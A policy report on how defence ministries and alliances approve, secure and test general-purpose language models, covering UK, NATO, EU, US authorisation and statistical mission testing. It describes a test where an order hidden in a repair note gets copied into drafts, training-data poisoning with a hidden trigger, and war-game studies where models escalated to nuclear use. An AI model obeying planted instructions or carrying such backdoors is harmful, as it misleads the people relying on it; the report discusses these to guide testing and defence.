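These rules suit a model the ministry commissions better than one it buys off the shelf. JSP 936 requires staff to document the origin of all the data used to train and test a model, but developers of commercial language models rarely disclose theirs. A team that cannot comply may "tailor" the requirement, but must then assess and manage the added risk. The ministry's cover note calls the publication in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state". An official who buys a commercial model will probably have to tailor some requirements, and should record which ones the model does not meet, why, and who accepted the extra risk. JSP 936 forbids adopting a model if the gaps leave too much risk.

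There is little evidence yet on how well the system works. *Laying the Groundwork*, which relies on self-reporting by the organisations, places implementation at a "formative stage" and reports that over half of them have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on a freedom of information request, that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This may well comply with JSP 936, under which users of low-risk office tools remain responsible for checking the output. But if a model turned out to have a fault, the ministry would have trouble finding the affected policy documents.

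War on the Rocks calls for mandatory testing and more transparency. JSP 936 already obliges project teams to test, but it cannot oblige an American developer to give them access to its model. British evaluators' access to frontier models depends on "trust and goodwill", according to War on the Rocks, and some policymakers fear that the United States could cut off a model in military use. The partnership on AI and autonomy that Britain announced with the United States on 22 September 2026 aims to make the two forces more interoperable, but it could also deepen Britain's dependence on American models. An official should at least know whether the model runs on servers that the ministry controls and how staff would work without it.

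### NATO

NATO's members apply their own rules to their own forces. For the whole alliance, NATO (2022) lists six principles of responsible use: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. The principles cover AI in general and do not set levels of approval. A Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board helps members put them into practice. NATO describes the board as a forum and a focal point rather than a body that licenses systems.

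In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard that would show whether a project follows the principles. NATO (2023) expected it to be ready by the end of that year, but JSP 936 still described it as under development in November 2024. Without such a standard, buyers have no agreed way to check a supplier's claim that it follows the principles.

NATO has bought software that includes general-purpose models. Its Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) finalised the purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). DefenseScoop reports that the alliance took only six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, and lists large language models first among the product's AI applications. The customer is Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for NATO's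 operations. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes the software as deployed across that command by August.

NATO may have tested Maven adequately despite buying it quickly. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) notes that American combatant commands already used Maven heavily. The alliance could draw on their experience, but its version serves other users with other data, so American results would only partly apply. Janes quotes Vice Admiral Morley as saying that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" and had to be careful about how data went in and came out. NATO does not appear to have published its test results or named the official who accepted the residual risk.

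### The European Union's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI sold or used in the Union. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. It also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged. The Act therefore does not require tests for purely military uses or name an official to approve them.

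Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, which guides interpretation but is not binding, covers commercial products with both civilian and military customers. Suppose a company sells the same document assistant to hospitals and an army. The company must meet the Act's requirements because it sells to hospitals, but the army's use stays outside the Act. If the army later lends its copy to the police for criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use, and the police must make sure the assistant complies. A gendarmerie with both military and police duties could fall under the Act for some uses and outside it for others.

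The EU AI Act is less clear about the model inside the assistant, because Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" and does not mention models. The Act treats models and systems separately, and places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. They must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also run adversarial tests and report serious incidents.

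Read literally, these duties apply to any general-purpose model on the EU market, even one that only armies buy. The opposing reading relies on the purpose of the exclusion, which is to leave defence to the member states. On that reading, it would be odd if the European Commission could demand the documents for a model built solely for a defence ministry but not those for the software around it. The choice matters mainly for a separate version that the developer trains for armed forces and sells to nobody else, because civilian sales of a model bring in the duties under either reading. The literal reading follows the wording more closely, but a defence ministry would have a serious argument against it.

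An official in an EU country can ask a supplier for the documents it already prepares for the civilian market. These documents may describe a different version of the model, however, and will contain little about military tasks. The training summary would also help a British team investigate where the training data came from, although it is far from a full record.

### France, Australia and India

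France has concentrated on who supplies the model. Its defence ministry set up an AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer of general-purpose models. The agreement, which AMIAD manages, gives the armed forces and several associated public bodies access to Mistral's models. Using a domestic supplier makes it less likely that a foreign government could cut off the model, but does not make the model's summaries more accurate. The ministry does not appear to have published approval levels like those in JSP 936 for individual uses.

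Australia's general rules for AI in government, updated from 15 December 2025 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026), do not cover the defence portfolio. Defence may choose to adopt parts of them, according to the Australian Government Architecture, an official guide to such policies. Defence also has its own policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). The department's web page on AI summarises the obligations as complying with domestic and international law, following principles such as individual accountability, and applying controls in proportion to risk. As summarised, these obligations do not specify who must sign off on a project.

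Individual accountability also leaves commanders unsure how much checking is enough before they order a strike that an AI system recommends. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, argues that published doctrine does not yet set a standard for this.

India's Chief of Defence Staff launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The government presented it as guidance for people who build and evaluate military AI, so it deals with testing more directly than NATO's principles do. The public announcement does not name an approving official or single out general-purpose models.

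### China

Procurement records give the best public evidence on China. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen tenders from that year in which People's Liberation Army bodies mentioned DeepSeek's models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A tender shows what a unit wants to buy, but not whether it received a working system or used it in operations.

China's official texts contain little about military purchases of general-purpose AI models. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, cover services offered to the public, so they do not govern a model that the army runs for its own staff. China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls on states to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control but does not describe how China's own forces do so. It is not publicly known who approves a general-purpose model in the Chinese armed forces, whether riskier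 uses need higher-level approval, or what tests the model has to pass.

### The systems compared

| System | Who approves a use | Does approval rise with risk? | Testing | General-purpose models named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The organisation itself, up to the Second Permanent Under Secretary or ministers | Yes, with residual risk | Across defined operating conditions, and again after updates | Yes |
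| NATO | Members for their own forces; not public for Maven | The principles set no levels | Certification standard still under development in late 2024 | Not in the principles; yes in the description of Maven |
| EU AI Act | Nobody under the Act, if the use is purely military | Not for military uses | None for military uses; duties for suppliers with civilian customers | Yes |
| France | Not public | Not public | Not public | Yes, through the Mistral agreement |
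| Australia | Accountable individuals | Controls are proportionate to risk | Part of those controls | The public summary covers AI in general |
| India | Not named in the announcement | Not stated | Evaluation against five principles | No |
| China | Not public | Not public | Not public | Only in procurement records |

### One model in a joint headquarters

Suppose Britain and the United States buy the same American model to rank possible targets. The British Army tests it on 300 past cases in which officers had ten minutes for each target. The Army rates the residual risk as moderate and approves the model on its own authority. An American command accepts the security risk and treats the ranking as advice to an officer, so no senior weapons review takes place. Both countries then send staff to a NATO headquarters that runs a newer version of the model on its own network, using reports from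 six countries. There, the model nominates 30 targets an hour for two officers, which gives each officer four minutes per target.

The British approval is out of date, because JSP 936 requires new tests after an update, an analysis of the differences between the tested and actual environments, and a new review of human control when the context changes. Officers who have four minutes instead of ten may miss more errors. If the rating rises to major, the decision moves from the Army to a body that oversees all of defence. The American approval also has a gap, because the command accepted the risk of running the model on a different network.

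Britain could try to avoid the problem by having only American officers operate the model and hand the finished list to a British officer, who might then order a strike by British aircraft. But JSP 936 counts AI outputs among the things that allies may share, and it requires the Responsible AI Senior Officer to be satisfied that any foreign AI Britain uses meets British policy. One reading is that the list itself therefore needs British assurance. A narrower reading would treat it as ordinary allied intelligence, which officers assess as they always have. The first reading fits the wording better, and it is more cautious, since the British officer cannot tell from the list which reports the model overlooked. The officer should at least know that a model produced the ranking. JSP 936 requires such a label on British products, but it cannot require American staff to add one.

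The two countries also need to agree on who can stop the model. If it began to rank destroyed buildings first, JSP 936 would require British staff to take it out of use until a review. They could stop using it themselves, but they might have no authority over the headquarters' server. NATO's principle of governability applies to both countries but does not give either of them the authority to shut the model down.

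Before using the model, the two countries should agree in writing on the version, the data sources, the label, the minimum review time for each target and who can shut the model down. The simplest solution is to apply the stricter condition to everyone. At ten minutes for each target, two officers can review 12 targets an hour instead of 30, and the commander has to decide whether that pace is fast enough for the operation.

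## Authorising the system that contains the model

An American command that wants to run a model on its network needs an authority to operate, which is formal permission to run an information system. An authorising official grants it after reading a file of evidence on the system's security. DoD Instruction 8510.01 requires this authorisation for every Pentagon system, and a guide from the department's chief information officer explains the process for systems that contain AI.

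### The guide and its status

The second version of the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) is dated 14 July 2025. Its main addition to the July 2024 version is a set of security controls for assessing models. No later version appears to be public. The Department of War's *Library*, the chief information officer's web page of policies, still listed the guide in July 2026 but gave no version number, so an official should check the date on the document itself.

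The guide offers "tailoring guidance and best practices", and a command may satisfy Instruction 8510.01 in other ways. Since September 2026, however, AI services used to write the Department of War's proprietary software have had to follow the guide. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the department's instruction on software development, allows staff to use only services whose developers met the guide's cybersecurity requirements. The supplier must also guarantee by contract that it will not share government data and prompts or use them to train outside models. The guide mostly leaves each organisation to choose the controls that suit its system, so it is unclear what meeting its requirements involves.

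In September 2025 the Department of War introduced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct built around automation and continuous monitoring. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that it replaces the Risk Management Framework, which Instruction 8510.01 establishes. Yet the chief information officer's library still listed the instruction ten months later, and the software instruction of September 2026 still relies on authorities to operate and on the older assessment procedure for components. Officials should therefore keep following Instruction 8510.01 until the department formally cancels or rewrites it.

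### Separate routes for the platform and the model

The guide divides an AI system into the model and an infrastructure layer of servers, storage, network and security services that host the model. The infrastructure needs an authority to operate, but the model does not get its own. It goes through Assess Only, a procedure in which specialists assess a component's security and add the results to the file of the system that will contain it. The authorising official then decides whether to authorise the whole system within its authorisation boundary, the line around everything the authority covers.

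This division applies wherever the model runs. An office server goes through the full authorisation process, and a commercial cloud follows the Pentagon's cloud security requirements. In both cases, evidence about the model goes into the host's file. A drone that carries the model needs the authority to operate and must also comply with Directive 3000.09.

The arrangement makes sense because much of the risk depends on the data and tools that the platform gives the model, so an assessment of the model alone would provide little information. It also saves time. According to the guide, adding a model to an approved system will "typically not require a new system authorization", although the authorising official makes that decision and should issue a new authorisation if the model changes the system's risk. The drawback is that the model's evidence is added to an already approved file, and a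 busy official may read it less closely than a new application.

### Preparing a file for a logistics office

Suppose an army depot's logistics office keeps its stock and repair records on a cloud platform that already has an authority to operate. The office wants to add a closed commercial language model, which means the supplier keeps the training data and weights (the numbers that make up the model) secret. Clerks would ask it which vehicles are waiting for a gearbox, and it would draft orders for a clerk to send. The supplier would install the model on the platform's servers.

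In the preparation step, the office names the people responsible and records what data the model will read, such as stock levels, repair histories and mechanics' names. It also records where the platform stores the clerks' questions, how long it keeps them and whether the supplier can see them. The guide recommends starting the data security plan before the purchase, when the office can still write its security terms into the contract.

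Categorisation rates the harm that a security failure would cause, usually as low, moderate or high. The office makes three ratings:

- Confidentiality is moderate, because the records are sensitive but unclassified.
- Integrity is moderate, because a falsified stock figure could leave a unit without parts.
- Availability is low, as long as clerks can still search the records themselves when the model is down.

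Adding the model could raise the confidentiality rating. If it read every depot's records, it could work out which brigades cannot move, and the guide tells teams to consider this kind of aggregation. The guide also recommends reviewing the system's output at least at every re-authorisation, in case the output needs a higher category. The office could avoid the problem by giving the model only the records of the office's own depot.

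The office next selects controls, the specific safeguards the system needs, from a catalogue for national security systems. To help it choose, the guide lists attacks on AI from ATLAS, a public database run by the research organisation MITRE, and suggests controls against them. The guide has about 120 entries for a deployed system, each marked as relevant to the infrastructure, the model or both. They include checks on inputs, filters on outputs, an inventory of components and an emergency shutoff.

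Some entries make sense only if the platform implements the control. The guide assigns multifactor login to the model, for example, although a file of numbers cannot check anybody's identity. The depot's platform already checks every clerk's identity, so the office can record the control as inherited once it has confirmed that clerks cannot reach the model any other way. If engineers left open a test address that bypasses the login page, the office would be recording a control that does not work.

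The office may leave out controls that do not fit, but it must record each omission in the security plan so the authorising official can judge it. Engineers then implement the remaining controls, and a security control assessor checks them.

### The evidence on a closed model

The assessor needs evidence on the model as well as on the platform. The table lists the evidence the guide asks for. The last column is an estimate of what a buyer can usually obtain for a closed model, though contracts vary.

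| Evidence | What the assessor needs to know | What a buyer can usually obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who built and supplied the model, and whether the file is genuine | The supplier's identity, the contract and a way to verify the file |
| Training background | Which data and methods shaped the model, and who could have tampered with them | A general summary, rarely the data |
| Software bill of materials | Which software components the product contains | A list for the software that runs the model, if the contract requires it |
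| Scan results | Known flaws in the software and its settings | Full scans of the government's servers, and the supplier's own reports on its side |
| Security test results | How well the model and platform withstand attack | The supplier's tests and the buyer's own |
| Change records | Which version the tests covered and what has changed since | Version numbers and release notes |

A software bill of materials lists the components in a software product. If researchers later discover a flaw in a common library, the depot can check the list within minutes to see whether its product contains that library. The list would not help if someone had planted misleading text in the model's training data, because it describes the program around the model.

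Training background is therefore the largest gap. According to the guide, an attacker who alters training data can embed a hard-to-detect weakness that a particular input later activates. The depot could ask the model 500 ordinary questions without using the phrase that triggers the weakness. The depot can also compute a digital fingerprint of the model file on delivery and check regularly that the file still matches. That would reveal whether someone had replaced the file on the depot's servers, but not whether someone had tampered with it at the supplier before delivery.

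An office can obtain more from a supplier if it asks before signing the contract. The software instruction requires Pentagon organisations to collect bills of materials for commercial software and to require suppliers to report critical or actively exploited flaws as a condition of deployment or continued use. The depot could add a right to run its own attacks on the model and a promise of notice before the supplier replaces the model version. A large supplier may refuse such terms to one depot but accept them in a contract for the whole department.

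The security framework that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 act could eventually help. *CMMC For AI?* (Ferraro, 2026) explains that it will cover source code, model weights, and the data and methods used in development. But the framework is meant to make contractors protect these things, so a supplier could comply fully without showing the depot its training data.

The framework will also become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that checks how defence contractors protect sensitive information. That programme is now in doubt. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that a memorandum of 3 September 2026 told contracting officers to remove the programme's third-party assessments from contracts. Contractors still have their basic security duties. The department had cited an estimated cost of $593,800 per certification for small businesses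 that needed an outside assessment, which is a serious burden for a small company but a minor one for a frontier model developer. While the suspension lasts, the depot will have to rely more often on contractors' own statements about their security.

### What the official can do with unresolved findings

Suppose the assessor's report on the depot's model contains three findings.

- A scan has found a serious flaw in the library that passes questions to the model. A fix is available.
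- Testers hid an order for 500 gearboxes in a repair note, and the model copied it into a draft order in 6 of 50 attempts. No complete fix exists.
- The supplier refuses to describe its training data beyond a one-page summary.

The library flaw is the easiest to deal with. Administrators install the fix, and the technical team then retests the model, as the guide requires, in case the change has affected how it works.

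When a team cannot fix a high or critical finding before deployment, the guide lets the authorising official either refuse the authority to operate or accept the finding and justify that decision in a plan of action and milestones. This plan lists each known weakness, who will deal with it, how and by when. The justification must describe the residual risk. If the office has skipped steps or has too little evidence, the official can grant only a limited authority to operate with conditions, and the gaps go into the plan.

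For the hidden order, the official could allow the model to draft orders, provided it cannot send them and a second clerk approves any order for more than 20 parts. The plan might give the platform's engineers 60 days to install a filter and repeat the 50 attempts. If the filter is late or does not work, the official should switch off the drafting function or explain in writing why the risk is still acceptable. The official would do better to refuse authorisation if the office insisted that the model send orders itself.

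A plan of action assumes that somebody will correct the weakness, so it is a poor fit for the missing training information, which the depot cannot make the supplier disclose. If the office moves the deadline each year, a permanent risk will look temporary. It would be more honest to mark the entry as an accepted risk and give the reason, for instance that the model reads one depot's unclassified records and cannot send anything. The official could reconsider the risk when the contract comes up for renewal.

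With these limits, the official could reasonably keep the model under the platform's existing authority. If the office later wants approved drafts to go straight into the army-wide ordering system, the platform would need a security agreement with that system's owner, and the official should consider a new authorisation because a bad order could have wider effects. The last step, monitoring, begins once the model is in use and includes a review of the controls at least once a year.

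### What the authority to operate leaves out

The process covers only security, so the depot's model could have no open findings and still give the wrong stock figure in 4 of every 100 answers. Under the guide, authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions about risk. The guide sets no performance standard and refers readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of guidance from the Pentagon's AI office.

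There is a case for this division of labour, because a cybersecurity specialist cannot tell whether four wrong answers in 100 are tolerable at a depot, whereas the head of logistics probably can. However, the guide does not require the head of logistics to sign anything. Clerks who see that the system has an authority to operate may assume that somebody has checked its answers.

The software instruction partly closes this gap. For each "AI-enabled capability", it requires Pentagon organisations to define measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and monitor them during use. The instruction applies to almost all of the department's software, so this requirement probably extends beyond coding tools, although a sponsor might argue otherwise because it appears in a part on AI in software development. It would be strange to require benchmarks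 for a coding assistant and none for a model that orders gearboxes. The instruction sets no pass mark, so before signing, an authorising official can ask for the name of the person who accepted the error rate.

The guide also does not apply retroactively. Organisations are supposed to use it when they upgrade an existing system and in their annual reviews, so a model that entered service before July 2024 may have much less documentation than a newer one. An official who inherits such a system should check the date of the model's assessment as well as the date of the authority to operate.

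There is also no general test of when the evidence is sufficient. The guide says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer", and each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. Two officials could read the depot's file and reach opposite decisions without breaking a rule. The guide advises technical teams to ask the authorising official what each stage must demonstrate. The official should put the answer in writing before the tests begin, for example that no hidden order may reach a draft in 200 attempts. An official who sets the limit after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one the model has already met.

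### How ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil

When GenAI.mil opened, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's Claude would soon join Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok went live only on 31 August 2026, ChatGPT after the months of security testing that Tucker reported. The dispute over Anthropic's usage terms kept Claude off the platform, so a supplier can be excluded for reasons unrelated to security testing.

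According to Vincent, the department's announcements indicate that both new models cleared Impact Level 5, the platform's security grade. That grade applies to the environment that stores and processes the data, not to the accuracy of the models' answers.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the test results, any conditions on the approval or the name of the official who granted it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the wait of more than six months after the agreement with OpenAI was due to testing. Contract negotiations and work on the military version may also have taken time. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the tests found serious problems that OpenAI then fixed, which would be the best justification for the wait.

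The approved product will also change. The military version of ChatGPT launched with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are assistants that users set up for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms, and the department plans to add more features. A new chat window layout would hardly affect the security file, but a feature that let a custom GPT read a user's email would expose the model to text written by strangers. The authorising official should then ask whether the original tests covered that.

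### Speed and scrutiny

A War Department official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed" to deploy new capabilities faster than adversaries could adapt. Slow approval causes problems because staff who are waiting for it do the work by hand or are tempted to paste their documents into a public chatbot. A long assessment can also keep staff on an old version with security flaws that the supplier has already fixed in a newer one.

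Critics add that much of the traditional paperwork does little for security. An older paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, argues that preparing the framework's core documents had become a compliance exercise that significantly delayed urgent projects and raised their costs. *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management* (Sivesind, 2025) also criticises the framework's heavy reliance on static checklists. MeriTalk quotes Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as saying of contractor certification that "compliance doesn't equal security", because it only checks where a company stands at one moment.

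These criticisms are a stronger argument for better evidence than for less evidence. If a yearly check goes out of date quickly, the department could automate it and run it every day. The software instruction takes this approach, calling for automated testing throughout development. It also directs authorising officials to accept standard evidence from other parts of the department instead of repeating the work, and requires software projects to undergo periodic, independent government testing for ways to attack the system. Since February 2026, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) has set out procedures for cyber testing during development.

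Automated scanning also works better for ordinary software than for models. A scanner can compare the depot's software with a database of known flaws in minutes and repeat the check just as thoroughly every day. The database has no entry for a repair note that causes the model to order 500 gearboxes, so a person has to think of that attack, try it and judge whether the result matters. The guide warns that the AI scanning tools available to Pentagon teams do not yet replace the ordinary ones for infrastructure, so teams need both for now.

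The number of people affected should also influence the pace of authorisation. A mistake in the depot's model would reach a few dozen clerks, who know the stock and might notice it, while a weakness in a model on GenAI.mil could expose the documents of more than a million users. Several months of testing are easier to justify for the GenAI.mil model, especially if other offices can then reuse the results.

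For most requests, the official can base the level of scrutiny on what has changed. If the depot receives a new version of the same model, with the same records and permissions, the team could run the automated scans, repeat the hidden-order test and compare the error rates, perhaps within a few days. The 30-day target in Hegseth's memorandum is realistic for that kind of update. If the office wants to add records from other depots or let the model send orders, the earlier evidence no longer covers the main risk, and the official should wait for a new assessment even if that means missing the deadline.

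The authorising office needs assessors who understand models. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reports that the department is making AI a basic part of training for its cybersecurity staff. Until enough staff have completed that training, an authorising official should ask who tested the model and whether that person had tested one before.

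## Testing whether the model is fit for the mission

An authority to operate covers only a system's security. Mission testing measures how often the system fails at a particular job when the people who do that job use it.

### Turning "works well" into a claim that can fail

Testers need a claim that a count of errors could contradict. "The intelligence summariser works well" is not such a claim, because its supporters could call almost any result good. A division headquarters might instead test the claim that fewer than 1 percent of the one-page summaries its planners pass on describe a closed road or bridge as open. The claim would also specify that the planners have two days of training, use the model on the secret network to condense up to 20 reports into each summary, and have ten minutes to check it.

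If any part of this claim changes, the test must change too. Experienced analysts with no time limit would catch errors that a planner with ten minutes would miss, so a trial with analysts would reveal little about planners. The commander should set the tolerated rate, because the commander will act on the summaries and answer for the result.

Each type of error needs its own limit. A model that errs in 2 percent of its summaries may be acceptable if it only leaves out minor reports, but dangerous if all its errors concern bridges. The table gives limits that a headquarters might choose. The last column shows how many trials without that error would support each limit with 95 percent confidence.

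| Error in a summary | Tolerated rate | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a minor report | 10 percent | 29 |
| Turns "probably" into a plain statement | 5 percent | 59 |
| Describes a closed road or bridge as open | 1 percent | 299 |
| Puts a hospital in the wrong place | 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

### How many trials are enough

In each trial, a planner summarises a set of reports with the model's help and an analyst checks the summary. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The tester chooses n so that a model whose failure rate is exactly the tolerated limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of succeeding in every trial.

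For a failure rate limit of 1 percent, 0.99^n must be no more than 0.05, which first happens at 299 trials. For a limit of 0.1 percent, the number is 2,995. Dividing 3 by the limit gives almost the same answers. A demonstration with fifty perfect trials rules out only failure rates above about 6 percent.

A good model can also easily fail this test. A model that fails 0.5 percent of the time, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The tester can instead plan a longer test that allows one or two failures. Completing 473 trials with at most one failure, or 628 with at most two, supports the same claim. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because extending a 299-trial test to 473 trials after seeing a failure gives a bad model a second chance to pass.

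If checking takes 20 minutes per trial, three analysts can check 299 trials in about a week. Checking 2,995 would take six analysts a month, which is all 30 days that Hegseth's memorandum allows for deploying a new model. The commander should also convert the limit into daily errors. At 200 summaries a day, a failure rate just under 1 percent means almost two false reports about roads or bridges.

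### When a good result does not carry over

The calculation assumes independent trials. If a tester writes ten differently worded requests for each of 30 sets of reports, the 300 results are not independent, because a model that misreads a set once will probably misread it every time. The evidence is then closer to 30 trials than to 300.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose the model fails on 0.5 percent of clean reports and 10 percent of garbled radio transcripts. A test that used only clean reports would put its failure rate well under the 1 percent limit. But if one request in five involves a transcript, the failure rate in use is 2.4 percent. The tester can reduce this problem by drawing cases at random from the headquarters' recent requests. Such a sample will still contain few documents that an adversary wrote to mislead the model, so those need separate tests.

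Test results for one model version may not hold for the next, because the new version may fail on different cases or at a different rate. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that general-purpose models make the traditional approach of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. A change of supplier raises the same problem on a larger scale. In September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, a migration that *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes as fast-tracked. An office that had tested its summariser with Claude could not rely on those tests for the replacement model.

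A military that switches to a new supplier's model could reuse its test cases, as long as the supplier had never seen them. The second test would take less time because the analysts would already know the right answers. They could also examine the cases that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, since staff may have stopped checking for those errors.

### Benchmark scores and operational tests

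A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and testers usually run it on the model alone. It costs little to run and is repeatable, so it is useful for rejecting weak candidates. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI and should prefer tests of specific military uses to broad commercial scores. The common assessment framework that Congress wants by June 2027 could fill part of that gap.

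Commercial scores vary greatly with the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. HalluLens dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. Its questions also test recall without documents, whereas the summariser is given the reports. The figures are a good reason not to let planners use the summariser for general factual questions, but they do not predict its error rate on summaries.

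An operational test includes the staff and their working conditions, so it can detect whether staff trust the model too much or too little, which a benchmark of the model alone cannot. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates encourage too much trust. The Federation of American Scientists describes the opposite problem in a Pentagon research programme on autonomous air combat, where test pilots often overrode the system prematurely because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

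The headquarters could give the same 300 sets of reports to planners working alone, to the model alone, and to other planners working with the model. If the planners alone made 12 serious errors, the model alone made 15, and the combined teams made 6, the model would be helping. If the teams made 14, the planners would probably be accepting the model's mistakes, and giving them more time to check its work might help more than a better model would.

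If the network connection drops while the search software is collecting reports, the model might receive only 8 of 20 reports and write a fluent summary of those 8. The tester should also cut the connection during collection and count how often planners notice that reports are missing.

Such tests are easier to arrange before the Pentagon has bought the system. In a review of how the Pentagon tests weapons, GAO recommended involving testers in acquisition strategies, testing repeatedly during development and getting continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

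### The Pentagon's request for an evaluation harness

The Pentagon has asked industry for a tool that could do much of this work. On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the department, published a joint request with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the project, MYSTIC DEPOT, consists of benchmarks for government work and a harness, the software that connects to a model, runs the tests and scores the results. The agencies wanted it to work on unclassified systems, classified clouds and networks with no outside connection.

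The request covers most of what the headquarters would need, including comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together, a controlled simulation of "operational stress and network degradation", and automated attacks on the model. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, reports that the harness must accept any contractor's AI and give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". This neutrality matters because a supplier that helped write the test could tune its model to it. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that the benchmarks must also resist gaming and distinguish between levels of performance.

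Companies had until 24 March to respond. Neither agency appears to have announced a contract or published a result since then. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, did not mention the harness when he described the department's AI programmes to a House subcommittee in May. The agencies may be developing the harness out of public view, but an official with a model to approve now should plan to test it without the harness and can still use the request as a checklist.

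A finished test harness could run 2,995 trials of the model alone overnight, but planners would still need ten minutes per page in a trial of the whole team. The commander would also still have to decide how many false bridge reports are tolerable.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used war games to study a harder task, advising leaders in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, by having them play the governments of eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. The games began from three different situations, and each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in some games, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases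 a model used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, and an armed force would be unlikely to buy that version.

In 2025 Jensen and colleagues published the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, which asked seven newer models for recommendations in 400 expert-written scenarios instead of having them play out a war. The models often recommended more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A buyer who changes supplier could therefore get different advice even if both models summarise reports equally well.

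In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games, and no model ever chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so a test without deadlines would have made it look safer than it was.

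These studies can disprove a claim that a model never recommends nuclear use, and they can show which details of a scenario change its behaviour. They do not give the probability of a nuclear recommendation in a real crisis. The 95 percent figure comes from 21 games with similar rules that a researcher designed around nuclear confrontation, which are not a random sample of crises. The model's choices also took effect automatically in Payne's games and those of Rivera and colleagues, whereas a human staff can reject a model's advice.

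Advice could also influence a staff that does not follow it exactly. If a model lists four military options and no diplomatic one, officers may reject the most violent and still choose from the other three. To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign comparable staffs to work with or without the model, then compare their decisions. They should also let the situation change in response to those decisions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, observes that few tests of AI systems account for how the systems adapt to changing data. It wants a test bed that compares AI agents through questions and answers alone, which would suit closed commercial models.

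### Khlaaf's criticism of commercial models

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, doubts that commercial models are ready for critical military work. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she said that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the Pentagon took to award its four contracts of July 2025. She concluded from public evaluation results that the models would probably not meet the usual defence thresholds for systems that support critical military functions. She added that military and safety-critical systems had always required an independent assessment of the supplier's claims.

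Her example of what can go wrong was Grok, which praised Hitler in 2025 after its developer changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. The model's behaviour could change without retraining, so a tester should record the system prompt along with the version number and test again if either changes.

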